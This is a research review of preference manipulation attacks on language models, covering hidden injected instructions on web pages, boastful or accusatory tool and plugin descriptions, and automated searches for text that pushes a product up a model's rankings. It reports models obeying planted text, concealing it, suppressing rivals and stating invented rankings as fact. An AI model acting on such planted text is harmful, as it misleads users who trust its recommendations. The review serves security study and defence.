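# Adversarial text that steers language-model choices, and its effect on financial decisions

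## How can text on a web page affect what a language model picks?

A large language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies have connected these models to search engines, shops and other software, so people now ask them to choose a camera, a web page to rely on, a piece of software, a fund or a stock. To answer, the model reads text that other people wrote, and some of those people earn money if it picks their product. Adversarial text here means wording that an interested party places where the model will read it in order to change the choice. Much of the research concerns shopping and search, but adversarial text can also reach any model that reads outside material before it recommends an investment or triggers a trade.

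Each item the model chooses among is an *option*, and the option that the attacker wants chosen, or wants rejected, is the *target*.

### From a request to a recommendation

When a user types "recommend a camera", the system may answer from what the model learned in training, without searching the web. In that case, a page edited last week has no effect on the answer. ChatGPT ran no web search in 57.8% of repetitions in a 2026 audit by Schulte and colleagues, reviewed in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026).

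When the system does search, it follows roughly the sequence that *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes. One model rewrites the request as several simpler search queries. A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for each query. In some designs, another model summarises every page. A final model then receives the request with the pages or summaries and writes an answer with citations. In this step it acts as a *ranker*, meaning it orders or selects among candidate texts. Depending on the product, the final model may receive whole pages or only the short extracts that a search engine shows under its links, as *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) points out.

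Outsiders can get text into a language model's input when an application gives the model search results. For example, a camera maker writes a product page, a search engine retrieves it, and the application adds the page's text to the model's input alongside the user's question. The camera maker needs no access to the application. Outsiders' text can also come from sources other than web pages. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping assistant that summarises customer reviews, where a single review could promote one product or discredit the others. Assistants that call outside tools choose among them by reading descriptions that the tools' providers wrote.

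### Instructions and data in one stream

The application's developer also writes instructions for the model, and software combines these instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages into one text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool. A trusted prompt asks for a candidate's strengths and weaknesses, and the candidate's CV follows as untrusted data. If the candidate adds a line to the CV telling the model to declare them the best applicant, the model receives that line in the same input as the employer's request.

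Older software can keep instructions separate from data. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page and the database executes them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the commands in advance so that the database treats a visitor's entry only as data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent. A model computes a likely next token from all the text so far, so an instruction inside a CV enters the same computation as the employer's request. Developers can make attacks harder by marking outside text as data or training a model to prioritise the developer's instructions. David C regards these measures as additions to a technology that does not itself distinguish instructions from data, and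 he doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. He calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has authority of its own, which a less trusted party can induce it to use on their behalf.

A shopping assistant is harder to protect than a database because it has to let product pages influence its answer, whereas a database can store a visitor's text without acting on it. Even if a defense blocked every planted instruction, the seller's claims would remain in the input and could legitimately affect the choice.

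### From hidden text to preference manipulation

Long before chatbots existed, website owners edited their sites so that search engines would rank them higher, which is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Search companies encourage much of this, such as using descriptive page addresses, but forbid some methods. Google prohibits keyword stuffing (cramming a page with search terms), cloaking (showing the search engine one page and visitors another), buying links to raise a ranking, and hidden text, such as white letters on a white background. Hidden text works because visitors see the rendered page, while a program extracts the characters whatever their colour. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, Google clarified on 15 May 2026 that its existing spam rules also apply to AI-generated responses in Search.

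In November 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) for writing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. A traditional results page ranks sites, but an AI answer combines several sources into one text, so the researchers measured each source's share of the words in the answer, giving less weight to passages further down. They tested nine kinds of rewriting, including adding statistics, adding quotations and adopting a more authoritative tone. GEO covers both honest and deceptive writing, since a site owner can add either a true statistic or an invented one.

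SEO still matters. In May, Google (2026) announced guidance for site owners that describes SEO as the foundation of success in its AI features. Google says these features retrieve pages through its core Search ranking systems. But the sites they cite only loosely match the top search results. In another audit that Martinez reviews, Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of the domains cited in Google's AI Overviews (the summaries it places among search results) were not in the ordinary top ten, and 27% were not in the top hundred.

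A separate line of work came from computer security. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and in most early demonstrations the attacker typed instructions into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced *indirect prompt injection*, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that the model reads as data, such as a web page. When somebody's query retrieves the page, the model may obey the instructions. Greshake and colleagues suggested search engine optimization (SEO) as a way to get the page retrieved, and undisclosed advertising as one possible use.

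*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) traces hidden instructions in documents to March 2023, when the computer scientist Mark Riedl added white text to his home page and Microsoft's Bing then gave users a false account of him. By the end of that year, journalists had found job seekers trying the same technique in their CVs. By 2025, researchers had found hidden requests for favourable reviews in academic papers.

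In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues combined the security work with the SEO tradition in experiments on two live search products, Bing and Perplexity. They use the term *preference manipulation attack* for text that an interested party places in a model's input to change which option the model selects. The text can be planted instructions or claims that contain no instruction.

### Notation and measures

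Let q be the user's query and d₁, …, dₙ the descriptions of the n options in the model's input, for example the texts of n camera pages. The same input can produce different answers, because the model usually samples its words with some randomness and the application may change the order of the pages. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, therefore describe the outcome as a probability distribution over both sources of chance. In simplified form, write

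pᵢ(q; d₁, …, dₙ)

for the probability that the model picks option i. If the attacker replaces the target's description dₜ with a new version dₜ′ and everything else stays as it was, the effect of the edit is

Δₜ = pₜ(q; d₁, …, dₜ′, …, dₙ) − pₜ(q; d₁, …, dₜ, …, dₙ).

If the model must pick exactly one option, the options' probabilities sum to one, so any gain for the target is a loss for its rivals. The probabilities need not sum to one if the model may recommend several cameras or none. An attacker who wants to make the model less likely to recommend a rival edits their own page and checks whether the rival's probability falls.

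Researchers don't observe these probabilities directly, so they run the same request many times and estimate pᵢ from the *recommendation rate*, the share of runs in which the model recommends option i. The estimate is rough when there are few runs. With N independent runs, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). For an option with a probability near 50%, that is about 16 percentage points with ten runs and 5 with a hundred.

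The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs that end as the attacker wanted, but studies define success differently. In tests of plugins (add-on tools for a chatbot), Nestaas and colleagues count a run as a success if the model calls the attacker's plugin. In one of their news experiments, a run succeeds only if Bing cites the favoured newspaper and no other. Pfrommer and colleagues instead use an average score in which the first product mentioned earns n points, the next n − 1, and an unmentioned product none. An attack success rate also doesn't account for how often the target wins without an attack. A rate of 60% is a large effect if the target won 5% of the unattacked runs, but a very small one if it won 55%.

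Comparing the rates before and after an attack solves that problem, but the result depends on whether one divides or subtracts them. Suppose a text raises one camera's win rate from 2% of runs to 5%, and another's from 36% to 90%. Each is now 2.5 times as likely to win, but the first has gained 3 percentage points and the second 54. The largest possible ratio also depends on the starting rate. A camera that already wins 80% of runs can become at most 1.25 times as likely to win.

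Published figures on these effects need careful reading. The best-known claim for GEO is a gain in visibility of "up to 40%". Martinez traces it mainly to adding quotations, which raised a source's position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. That is a relative gain of 41%, or 7.9 percentage points, and it measures a share of text rather than the chance that a model recommends anything. In a test by Nestaas and colleagues, an attack raised a fictitious camera's recommendation rate against established brands from 34.0% to 59.4%, an increase of 25.4 points, to 1.75 times the starting rate. Their headline figure of 2.5 times compares the target with a similar fictitious rival after the attack. Bing had recommended both cameras in every run before the attack, so the target's rate could not rise, and the gap appeared only because Bing recommended the rival less often.

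### What the attacker controls

In the basic case, the attacker owns one page, tool description or product listing and can write anything on it. The attacker cannot change the user's question, the developer's instructions, the model's parameters or rivals' pages, and with a commercial product usually sees only the answers. Rivals may also be writing adversarial text on their own pages.

Most studies make the large assumption that the text reaches the model. Nestaas and colleagues state it openly. Their test pages ranked too low for ordinary queries to find, so in the main search experiments they told the search engines to look on the researchers' domain. They acknowledge that real users would be unlikely to phrase a request that way. Pfrommer and colleagues start from documents that a retrieval system has already selected. They limit the permitted edits so that the altered page should still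 match the same searches, and offer preliminary evidence that it does. GEO research mostly works the same way. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), comparing methods on a fixed pool of retrieved documents has become standard.

Martinez also accounts for the steps before the model has the page, by writing the chance of a citation as the product of three probabilities: that the system searches, that the search retrieves the page, and that the model cites the page once it has it. Suppose the system searches in 42% of runs and retrieves the attacker's page in 10% of those (an invented figure). A rise from 34.0% to 59.4% at the last stage then raises the overall chance from about 1.4% to 2.5%. That is still a 1.75-fold increase, but it adds only about one percentage point to the overall chance, compared with 25 at the last stage.

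Even that calculation assumes that the edit doesn't affect retrieval. In SAGEO Arena, a test environment by Kim and colleagues that Martinez reviews, rewriting only the body text of pages to suit AI answers cut their appearances in the top twenty retrieved results by about 9% and their final citations by 6%. An experiment that starts after retrieval measures how a model responds to text it has already received, not how often an attacker would succeed on the open web. Assuming that retrieval is unaffected is much safer when the assistant always reads the text, as with a review on a product page it is sure to open.

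### Disobeying the user and persuading the model

Once the text is in the model's input, it can affect the choice in two ways. An *injected instruction* is a command to the model, such as to name one camera and mention no other, and a model that complies has replaced the user's task with the attacker's. *Persuasive text* consists of reasons, claims or reviews that favour the target, without any commands. A model that picks a camera because of an invented award is still doing what the user asked, but with false evidence. *Optimised text* is wording that an attacker finds by automated search against a model, and it may resemble either kind.

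Nestaas and colleagues stress this difference because many defences target only instructions. Training a model to ignore orders in retrieved pages may do little against a page that only claims to sell the best camera. It is also hard to say when such a page becomes an attack. They give the example of a site that advertises "the best and cheapest smartphones" because people search for those words. Traditional SEO treats closely matching the query as good practice, and models also tend to favour pages that do this, even when their claims are false.

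Martinez proposes four conditions for legitimate optimisation: the rewritten page keeps its facts and qualifications true, its statistics and reviews can be verified, it informs the reader without hidden commands to the model, and it discloses its commercial intent and treats competitors fairly. An inspector could often check for hidden commands by reading the page's source. Checking whether a review is genuine or a rival product really is unsafe requires facts from outside the page, and a model comparing five cameras may have little information beyond what the sellers wrote.

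## What kinds of text change the choice?

Nestaas and colleagues wrote their attack texts by hand, using simple techniques from earlier work, and did not search for the strongest wording. They ordered the model to pick the target, greeted the model and praised the target to it, made extravagant claims, and accused rivals of wrongdoing. Many of their texts combine two or three of these approaches, so the results seldom show the effect of any one alone.

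### Orders, praise, boasts and accusations

On some of the camera pages, the researchers injected an instruction to recommend only the target, disguised as a message that the search engine's operator had added after the end of the search results. The model receives real operator messages in the same stream, so it may treat the imitation as genuine. On search engines, explicit orders worked best. Any shopper who saw such text would find it suspicious, so the researchers showed that it could be placed on the page in tiny white letters, and they told the model not to mention it. The answer can still reveal the attack. In one test, Bing left out a newspaper's stories and told the user that it could not summarise them "due to certain restrictions".

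A milder text greets the assistant by name and recommends the target as the best camera to buy. In some cases this text steered the model to the target even though it contained no command. The user has asked for a recommendation, and the attacker has supplied one in nearly the same words as the question, so the model can use it and still do what the user wanted. The greeting looks odd on a product page, but without it the text reads like ordinary advertising.

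Adversarial text works better when it repeats the user's wording. When the user asked for the best camera and the attacker's text used the same phrase, the target was the only camera named in 36% of the answers, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Some of that difference may come from the question itself, since asking for a single winner tends to produce a single name whatever the pages contain. Nestaas and colleagues also found that Bing became more selective when they asked which camera was the best one to buy.

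Exaggerated claims go further than a shop's usual praise: a seller might claim to be the only respected organisation in the field, or to be funding world peace. These claims give the model a reason to prefer the target, often one it cannot check. A careful buyer would probably dismiss them but may never see them, because an assistant that picks a plugin usually doesn't show its reasons.

Attackers can also discredit a competitor. In the researchers' examples, attackers called other cameras a threat to the user and a news story a government hoax meant to lure gullible tourists, so that the model would leave the rival out for the user's own good. Such warnings may work because developers train assistants to be careful with dangerous products and unreliable sources, though the experiments did not test that explanation. Ordinary search engine optimisation has no close equivalent. Nestaas and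 colleagues knew of no clear way for a site owner to push a competitor down the results, apart from removing links to it.

### The camera experiments

Nestaas and colleagues tested these texts on live products by putting 50 dummy pages on their laboratory's domain, spylab.ai. The pages described fictitious cameras, books and news stories, and some contained attack text. The researchers then asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to look up several of these items and make a recommendation. At the time, Bing passed its model only about 400 characters of each of these pages, so the researchers kept the pages and attacks short. They scored the answers with a program that looked for a phrase of recommendation followed by a product's name, and they checked hundreds of answers by hand.

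Bing chose the target camera 2.5 times as often as a similar rival in a test where all the cameras were fictitious and the target's page contained an injected instruction. The gap arose entirely because Bing chose the rival less often, so if the target stayed at 100%, the rival fell to about 40%.

In a harder test, the fictitious cameras competed with real ones. A typical request named four invented models and three real ones, from Fujifilm, Sony and Canon. Bing recommended the real cameras in 57.9% of runs, so an invented camera's rise from 34.0% to 59.4% brought it about level with established brands. In a similar test on Perplexity, attacking books were also competitive with real ones.

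The 34.0% that the published table gives as the rate before the attack seems to describe cameras that were competing against an attacker. According to the appendix, the table's numbers come from a plot in which every run included at least one attacking page, with separate lines for invented cameras with and without attack text. This reading would also explain why the table gives the real cameras exactly 57.9% both before and after the attack. In the test with only invented cameras, the attack lowered the rates of rival cameras. If it did so here too, the target's rate before the attack was above 34.0%, and the attack raised it by less than 25 percentage points.

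The wording of the requests is a larger limitation. They directed the search engine to spylab.ai, which put the attack in front of the model, and they listed the cameras by name, which implied that the user was already considering them. A real shopper would be more likely to ask for a good camera at a certain price, which would give an unknown brand neither advantage. The 59.4% is best read as the target's chance of being recommended once it is on the user's shortlist.

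Nestaas and colleagues ran another test in which the request did not direct the search engine to the attacking page. Their laboratory has an official website and a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and both appear in the top five results of a search for the laboratory's domain. In a footnote on the GitHub page, they claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory and told the model to repeat this and ignore the official site. They then asked each model on Perplexity for information about the laboratory ten times and counted the attempts in which the model read the GitHub page.

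GPT-4o repeated the claim in all eight counted runs and never cited the official site. Perplexity's default model also repeated it in all eight of its runs, and left out the official site in seven. Claude 3 Opus repeated the claim in all seven of its runs. It cited the official site in five, but in four of those it warned the user not to trust the site. The researchers judged that the text steered Bing in all five of its runs, although Bing did not normally cite the official site for this question.

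These results show that an attack can work without the user naming the page. However, they come from a search for one small laboratory, where the attacker already owned several of the top results, and a search for cameras has far more competition. But a page may not need to rank near the top. Nestaas and colleagues asked Bing Copilot about popular search topics from 2023, and in half of the searches Copilot read at least one page ranked outside the top ten of Bing's ordinary results.

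### Attacking from somebody else's page

Attack text can promote something from a page other than its own. Nestaas and colleagues invented a newspaper, the *Nachmittag Post*, and on a different news page placed text that promoted it and told the model to ignore every other source. Bing cited the *Nachmittag Post* alone in at most 25% of runs, compared with 95% to 100% when an attacking page promoted its own product. The attack worked best when Bing read the attacking page last.

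The rate may be lower because suppressing every other newspaper is difficult. When the researchers tried to suppress just one story, they succeeded about as often as in the product tests. That narrower attack was easy to notice because Bing tended to cite the page that made the accusation. In the *Nachmittag Post* test, by contrast, Bing did not mention the attacking page in 80% of the successful runs. A company could therefore benefit from text on an apparently unrelated site and deny involvement.

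### Choosing a news plugin

Nestaas and colleagues also tested whether a provider could get models to choose its plugin by rewriting the plugin's description. They offered GPT-4 and Claude 3 models several plugins for fetching news. Some drew on one source, such as the BBC or CNN, and one claimed to be neutral and to combine several sources. Without an attack, Claude 3 Opus preferred the neutral plugin, while GPT-4 Turbo preferred those with a single source.

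In the attacking description, the provider claimed that its plugin was the only one from a respected organisation. It accused the makers of all the others of human trafficking, money laundering and spreading misinformation, and added that every use of their plugins would earn them money. With an attack of this kind, a plugin became up to 7.2 times as likely to be chosen as other news plugins. In some cases its selection rate rose from zero to over 90%. (When several providers attacked at once, these gains shrank.)

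GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus chose plugins described as the best source of news on the internet about as often as plugins with no promotional text. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that mild praise is too weak but that highly exaggerated claims can succeed without an explicit instruction. The second conclusion is less secure than the first, because the attacking description they print ends by telling the model to use only the BBC plugin. That description also contains a boast and accusations, so we can't tell how much of the 7.2-fold figure came from each element.

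### Tools under the Model Context Protocol

A later study found that praise alone could be very effective. In late 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. A provider publishes a server that offers one or more tools, and the model chooses among them by reading their names and descriptions. Some providers charge for use, so they can earn money when a model picks their tools. Brave's search service, for example, costs about $5 per thousand calls.

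In *MPMA* (AAAI 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested eight kinds of server, including ones for weather, the time, web search and cryptocurrency prices. In each test, the attacker's server competed with five others that did the same job and had slightly reworded descriptions. The models choosing between them were DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o. The attacker's only change was to begin its server's description with a sentence calling the tool the best in the world.

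With the opening sentence added, the models chose the attacker's tool in 100% of runs in almost every combination of model and server. If all six tools had equal chances, each would be chosen 16.67% of the time. Putting the word "best" in the tool's name also reached 100% in most cases, but GPT-4o sometimes chose the renamed tool less often than chance. With DeepSeek-V3 and the time server, the opening sentence still achieved 100% as Wang and colleagues varied the number of competing servers from two to eleven.

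Each combination had only ten queries, so a score of 100% is less conclusive than it sounds. For seven of the eight servers, the queries were the same sentence with one detail changed, such as the city whose time the user wanted. A model that picks one tool for Tokyo will probably pick it for Paris, so ten successes of this kind are much weaker evidence than ten successes on independent queries.

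The figure of 16.67% is also an assumption, because models can favour a tool for its place in the list. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two identical tools, it used the first correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. If the attacker's tool in the MCP tests had a favoured position, it could have been chosen in far more than a sixth of the runs without any praise. Position is unlikely to explain all of the results, because different wordings for the same tool produced very different results.

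Wang and colleagues produced those other wordings by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the descriptions in four advertising styles. They then used an automated search to make the rewrites look less suspicious. The most successful style presented the tool as trusted by experts. With that style, four of the models chose the tool in 95% to 100% of runs on average, but GPT-4o chose it in only 22.5%. Emotional language was less effective, at 38.75% with Qwen3 and 53.75% with Claude. Averaged over all four styles, GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 22.19% of the time.

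Wang and colleagues speculate that GPT-4o has specific defences against such text. That is hard to reconcile with their own results, because a cruder manipulation, calling the tool the best in the world, worked almost everywhere. The advertising copy may have contained little that GPT-4o could use to distinguish one clock from another.

MCP users can read tool descriptions in the application and on the marketplaces that list them, so the researchers also measured how suspicious each version looked. Five language models acting as judges flagged 37.5% of the "best in the world" descriptions as suspicious, compared with 10% of the originals and at most 5% of the refined advertising versions. Even the bluntest boasts mostly passed, perhaps because people and models are used to sellers praising their own products.

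Praise also doesn't always work. In another test, run only on the time server, six of eight tools had manipulative names or descriptions and two were plain. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini always chose a plain tool, and their replies gave its straightforwardness as the reason.

### Why praise worked in one study and failed in the other

The slogans had different effects because the models faced different kinds of choices. The news plugins offered different things, and both models already preferred one sort to another, so a slogan had to overcome that preference. The MCP tools did the same job and had almost the same descriptions, so the model had little else to go on once one of them claimed to be the best. The strength of the wording doesn't explain the difference, since "best source of news on the internet" and "best tool in the world" are about equally boastful, and both came at the start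 of a description.

Experiments in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) support this explanation. The researchers took 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, each with one suitable tool, and added a second tool that differed only in its description and a number in its name. They ran every request with the tools in both orders so that position could not favour either. The table shows, for each model, the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

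| Sentence added to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that the tool is the most effective for the purpose | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Request to call the tool whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Both the claim and the request | 7.48 | 7.84 |
| Claim that the tool is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Claim that Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Claim of 10,000 users worldwide | 1.25 | 1.02 |

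Between identical tools, praise alone changed the choice, and it worked better than a request without praise. Combining the two worked better than either alone. The pattern also held beyond these two models. Across ten models, tools with assertive wording of this kind had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the originals.

Claims that have little to do with whether a tool suits the task also affected GPT-4.1's choices. It used a tool far more often when the description included a claim that somebody maintained the tool, and somewhat more often when the description mentioned a famous company. Famous names and user numbers had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. A seller who knows which model a shop uses could therefore tailor claims to that model.

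The other possible explanation is that the studies used different models. Nestaas and colleagues found praise ineffective with GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, while the later studies used mostly newer models, which may respond differently to advertising. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the older models identical tools, or by giving the newer ones tools with real differences and praising the worse one. Neither Nestaas and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues ran either test. Until someone does, the results support only the fairly narrow claim that unsupported praise can decide between options that otherwise look the same. They are much weaker evidence that praise can make a model choose a product despite other information showing that it is worse.

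Newer models have replaced those in the Nestaas and MPMA experiments, and Bing has changed too. Microsoft added protections after Nestaas and colleagues reported their attacks in March 2024, and in April Bing began giving its model much longer extracts from the researchers' pages, so they do not expect anyone to reproduce their exact results. The relative strength of the approaches may also have shifted. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*. They found that plain claims about a business's ranking, and planted lists with the business at the top, generally worked better than commands. Nestaas and colleagues had seen the reverse on search engines two years earlier.

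## How are more effective texts found automatically?

A program can try many wordings of an attack text, measure how each one changes the target's rank, and keep those that help, whereas a seller who writes the text by hand has to guess which wording will work on a model. The optimised text may be gibberish, a command, a fake review or ordinary sales copy, depending on the search method and the limits the attacker sets.

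### The problem the search has to solve

Pfrommer and colleagues state the problem formally. The attacker places an extra text a in front of the target's description dₜ, and chooses a to

maximise E[Sₜ(q; d₁, …, a + dₜ, …, dₙ)] over all a in A.

Sₜ is the points score described earlier, which runs from n for a first mention down to 0 for no mention. E is its average over repeated runs. A is the set of additions the attacker permits, such as those below a certain length or perplexity.

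Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of m tokens x₁, …, xₘ it is

exp(−(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

so a text whose tokens each had a probability of 1/30 has a perplexity of 30. Natural prose scores low and random characters score very high, which makes perplexity a cheap test for suspicious text.

An attacker could also maximise the probability that the target comes first, which can favour a different text from maximising the average score. Among eight products, a text that always puts the target second earns 7 points per answer. A text that puts the target first half the time, and otherwise makes the model omit it, averages only 4 points, but it is the better choice for an attacker who wants first place.

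A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens. No program can try them all, so every method needs a way to choose which to test.

### Searching with a model's gradients

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, gave the open model Llama-2 descriptions of ten fictitious coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. They inserted what they call a strategic text sequence into one machine's description. They wanted the model to begin its list with the target's name. If y is that opening, the search minimises the loss

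L(a) = −log p(y | q; d₁, …, dₜ with a inserted, …, dₙ),

which falls towards zero as the opening becomes certain.

The search starts from a row of dummy tokens. An algorithm called Greedy Coordinate Gradient uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how much replacing each token would reduce the loss. It picks a position at random, shortlists the most promising replacements, inserts one and repeats. Security researchers had used the same algorithm to make models give harmful answers despite their safety training. Computing the gradient requires the model's parameters, so an attacker can run this search only on a model whose parameters are available.

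Before the search, Llama-2 almost never recommended one target, a $199 machine called the ColdBrew Master. After 100 steps of the search, it was the top recommendation. The model's answer gave the price but still called the machine relatively inexpensive. The inserted text was a jumble of word fragments and symbols that gave no reason to buy anything.

In that experiment, the search fitted the text to one fixed order of machines, but a live system might retrieve them in any order. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore tested the finished text in 200 runs with the products shuffled. The text raised the ColdBrew Master's rank in only about 40% of runs and left it unchanged in nearly all the others. For the QuickBrew Express, an $89 machine that usually came second, the text lowered the rank about as often as it raised it.

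Shuffling the products at every step of the search removed much of the texts' dependence on product order. Each text then had to lower the loss across many orders, and the finished texts helped the target product far more often.

### Making the text readable

Gibberish is easy to catch with a perplexity filter or by reading the page, so in *StealthRank* (2025), Tang, Fan and colleagues used an objective with three terms. One rewards text that moves the target to the start of the answer, one rewards natural wording, and one penalises cues that would reveal the manipulation. Adjustable weights balance the three.

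StealthRank starts from a sentence that a language model wrote to promote the product. The program adjusts a score for every possible token at each position, rather than swapping whole tokens. It follows the gradient, adding random noise to explore other wordings, and must then convert the scores back into words.

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* that this conversion causes problems because good scores may not correspond to any good wording. In one of their examples, a novel with StealthRank's text ranked first after 299 steps but ninth after 999, even though the loss on the scores kept falling.

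Xing and colleagues build the text one token at a time. For each new token, gradients narrow the vocabulary to 512 candidates. The program then calculates exactly how each candidate affects ranking and readability, and chooses among them with some randomness. The weight on readability changes from word to word:

w = β(H_max − H)/H_max.

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token (a measure of its uncertainty), H_max is the maximum value of H, and β is a constant. The weight on readability is large when H is low, because only a few words would sound natural, and small when many words would fit, so the program can then choose whichever word helps the target most.

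The readable texts also worked better. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the target's average rank was 3.69 when the program optimized for both a high rank and readability, and 5.01 when it ignored readability. Xing and colleagues suggest that, without the readability constraint, the shortlist changed so much between steps that the search had trouble converging. Optimizing for readability alone gave an average rank of 5.81, so the benefit did not come just from making the description longer.

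Xing and colleagues' comparison casts doubt on the earlier methods. They tested four small open models on three types of product. With ten products in random order, the average rank should be 5.5. The target's average rank was worse than that in all twelve combinations of model and product type under Kumar and Lakkaraju's method, and in seven of the twelve under StealthRank. However, 5.5 is a calculated figure, and the true average without an attack would be higher if the models sometimes left products out and the scoring ranked those last. If Xing and colleagues ran Kumar and Lakkaraju's search with the products in a fixed order, the poor result is also close to what Kumar and Lakkaraju had found.

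The newer method fails in two ways. It sometimes adds fluent filler to the description that doesn't affect the rank. It also sometimes adds the same phrases, such as a mention of a stainless steel body, to many different products, which a shop could detect by looking for duplicates.

### Letting a language model revise the text

Outsiders cannot compute gradients for most commercial models, but they can submit a page, read the model's answer, and try again with a revised page. Query-based methods use a second language model to revise the page.

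Pfrommer and colleagues adapted a tree search that security researchers devised to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules. The attacking model proposes several versions of an injected prompt, receives the results and uses them to write further versions. The researchers tested the search on real manufacturers' pages for eight brands in each of 50 product categories, and report that it reliably promoted low-ranked products.

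In SIREN, a method by Caville and colleagues, an attacking model makes a single series of revisions to one page from a set that the tested model has already retrieved. The tested model answers from the edited page and its unchanged competitors, and a judging model reports the edited page's new rank to the attacking model. The attacking model has up to 20 attempts, and in each trial it may use only one of 23 techniques, such as planting a list or hiding a claim in an image's description.

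The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 to recommend restaurants, hotels and wildlife tours. The target reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but on the first attempt in only 12. Without any edit, it never came first in 160 runs. The 124 trials cover only eight combinations of request and model, so they provide less evidence than 124 independent trials would. The first 92 trials covered every technique and had a success rate of 43.5%, while the other 32 used only techniques that had done well in the first 92.

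A search that stops at its first success may have found a text that worked only by chance. To check this, Caville and colleagues replayed each of the 62 winning texts in ten fresh sessions. The target came first in 80.5% of the replays (93.6% on Haiku and 58.3% on Sonnet).

In one trial on Sonnet, the target was a tour operator, and the attacking model could write only in the titles and descriptions of links and images on the operator's own page. When it wrote general praise, Sonnet gave the operator an honourable mention. On the seventh attempt, the attacking model imitated the ratings and review counts that Sonnet had cited for rivals. The operator rose to second place, though Sonnet presented the figures as the operator's own claims. When the attacking model repeated the claim across many more links, the operator dropped out of the list. The attacking model then undid that change, and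 Sonnet put the operator first and stated the invented ranking as fact. Caville and colleagues did not test 20 unguided attempts for comparison, so their results don't show how much of the success came from feedback and how much from trying repeatedly.

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. Their method, CORE, has a query-based version and a gradient-based version. They took 200 products in each of 15 categories, collected Amazon's top ten search results for each product, and tried to promote the last result in each list.

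In the query-based version, a language model writes an argument for ranking the products in the order the attacker wants. The program adds the argument to the target product's description, prompts the tested model for a ranking and compares the result with the desired ranking. If the two rankings differ too much, a language model revises the argument. The argument is written as a shopper's reasoning in one variant and as a review by a buyer who has compared the product with alternatives in another.

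The gradient-based version uses Llama-3.1-8B as a substitute for the commercial model. The researchers show it examples of the commercial model's rankings to imitate.

With the best strategy, the target came first in 80.3% of trials, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3. In five of the categories, including toys and clothing, GPT-4o put the target first in 81% to 85% of trials when the text was query-based, compared with 35% to 37% when it was found using the substitute model.

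The two versions also produce different kinds of text, so this gap does not measure how much an attacker gains from access to the real model. The query-based texts give reasons in fluent prose, while the strings are 20 tokens long and have a perplexity between 1,000 and 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary listings. The reported starting rate of 0% is almost automatic, because Jin and colleagues used the original ranking as the baseline and chose the last item as the target.

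### Learning to rewrite sales copy

A shop with thousands of listings may prefer one rewriting method that works on all of them to a separate search for each, and it can't know what each shopper will ask. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation with 13,746 shopping requests based on posts in a Reddit forum about durable goods, each paired with ten Amazon listings. One language model rewrites one of the listings without seeing the request, and another ranks all ten before and after the change.

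In this test the program searches for a good instruction to the rewriting model, which can then apply it to any product. If π is the instruction, the objective is to maximise

E[r_before − r_after(π)],

the average number of places a listing gains across requests, listings and ranking models. The instruction also requires the rewriting model to keep to the facts. After each batch of rewrites, a further model reads the results from four ranking models and proposes a better instruction.

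Bagga and colleagues started from fifteen hand-written instructions, most of which lowered the listings' rankings. Asking for advertising style moved a listing down by 1.2 to 2.3 places on average, depending on the ranking model. Boasting had worked far better in the MCP experiments, but the tools there were nearly identical, whereas the Amazon listings differed in substance. Bagga and colleagues also told their ranking models to mark down descriptions that seemed manipulative.

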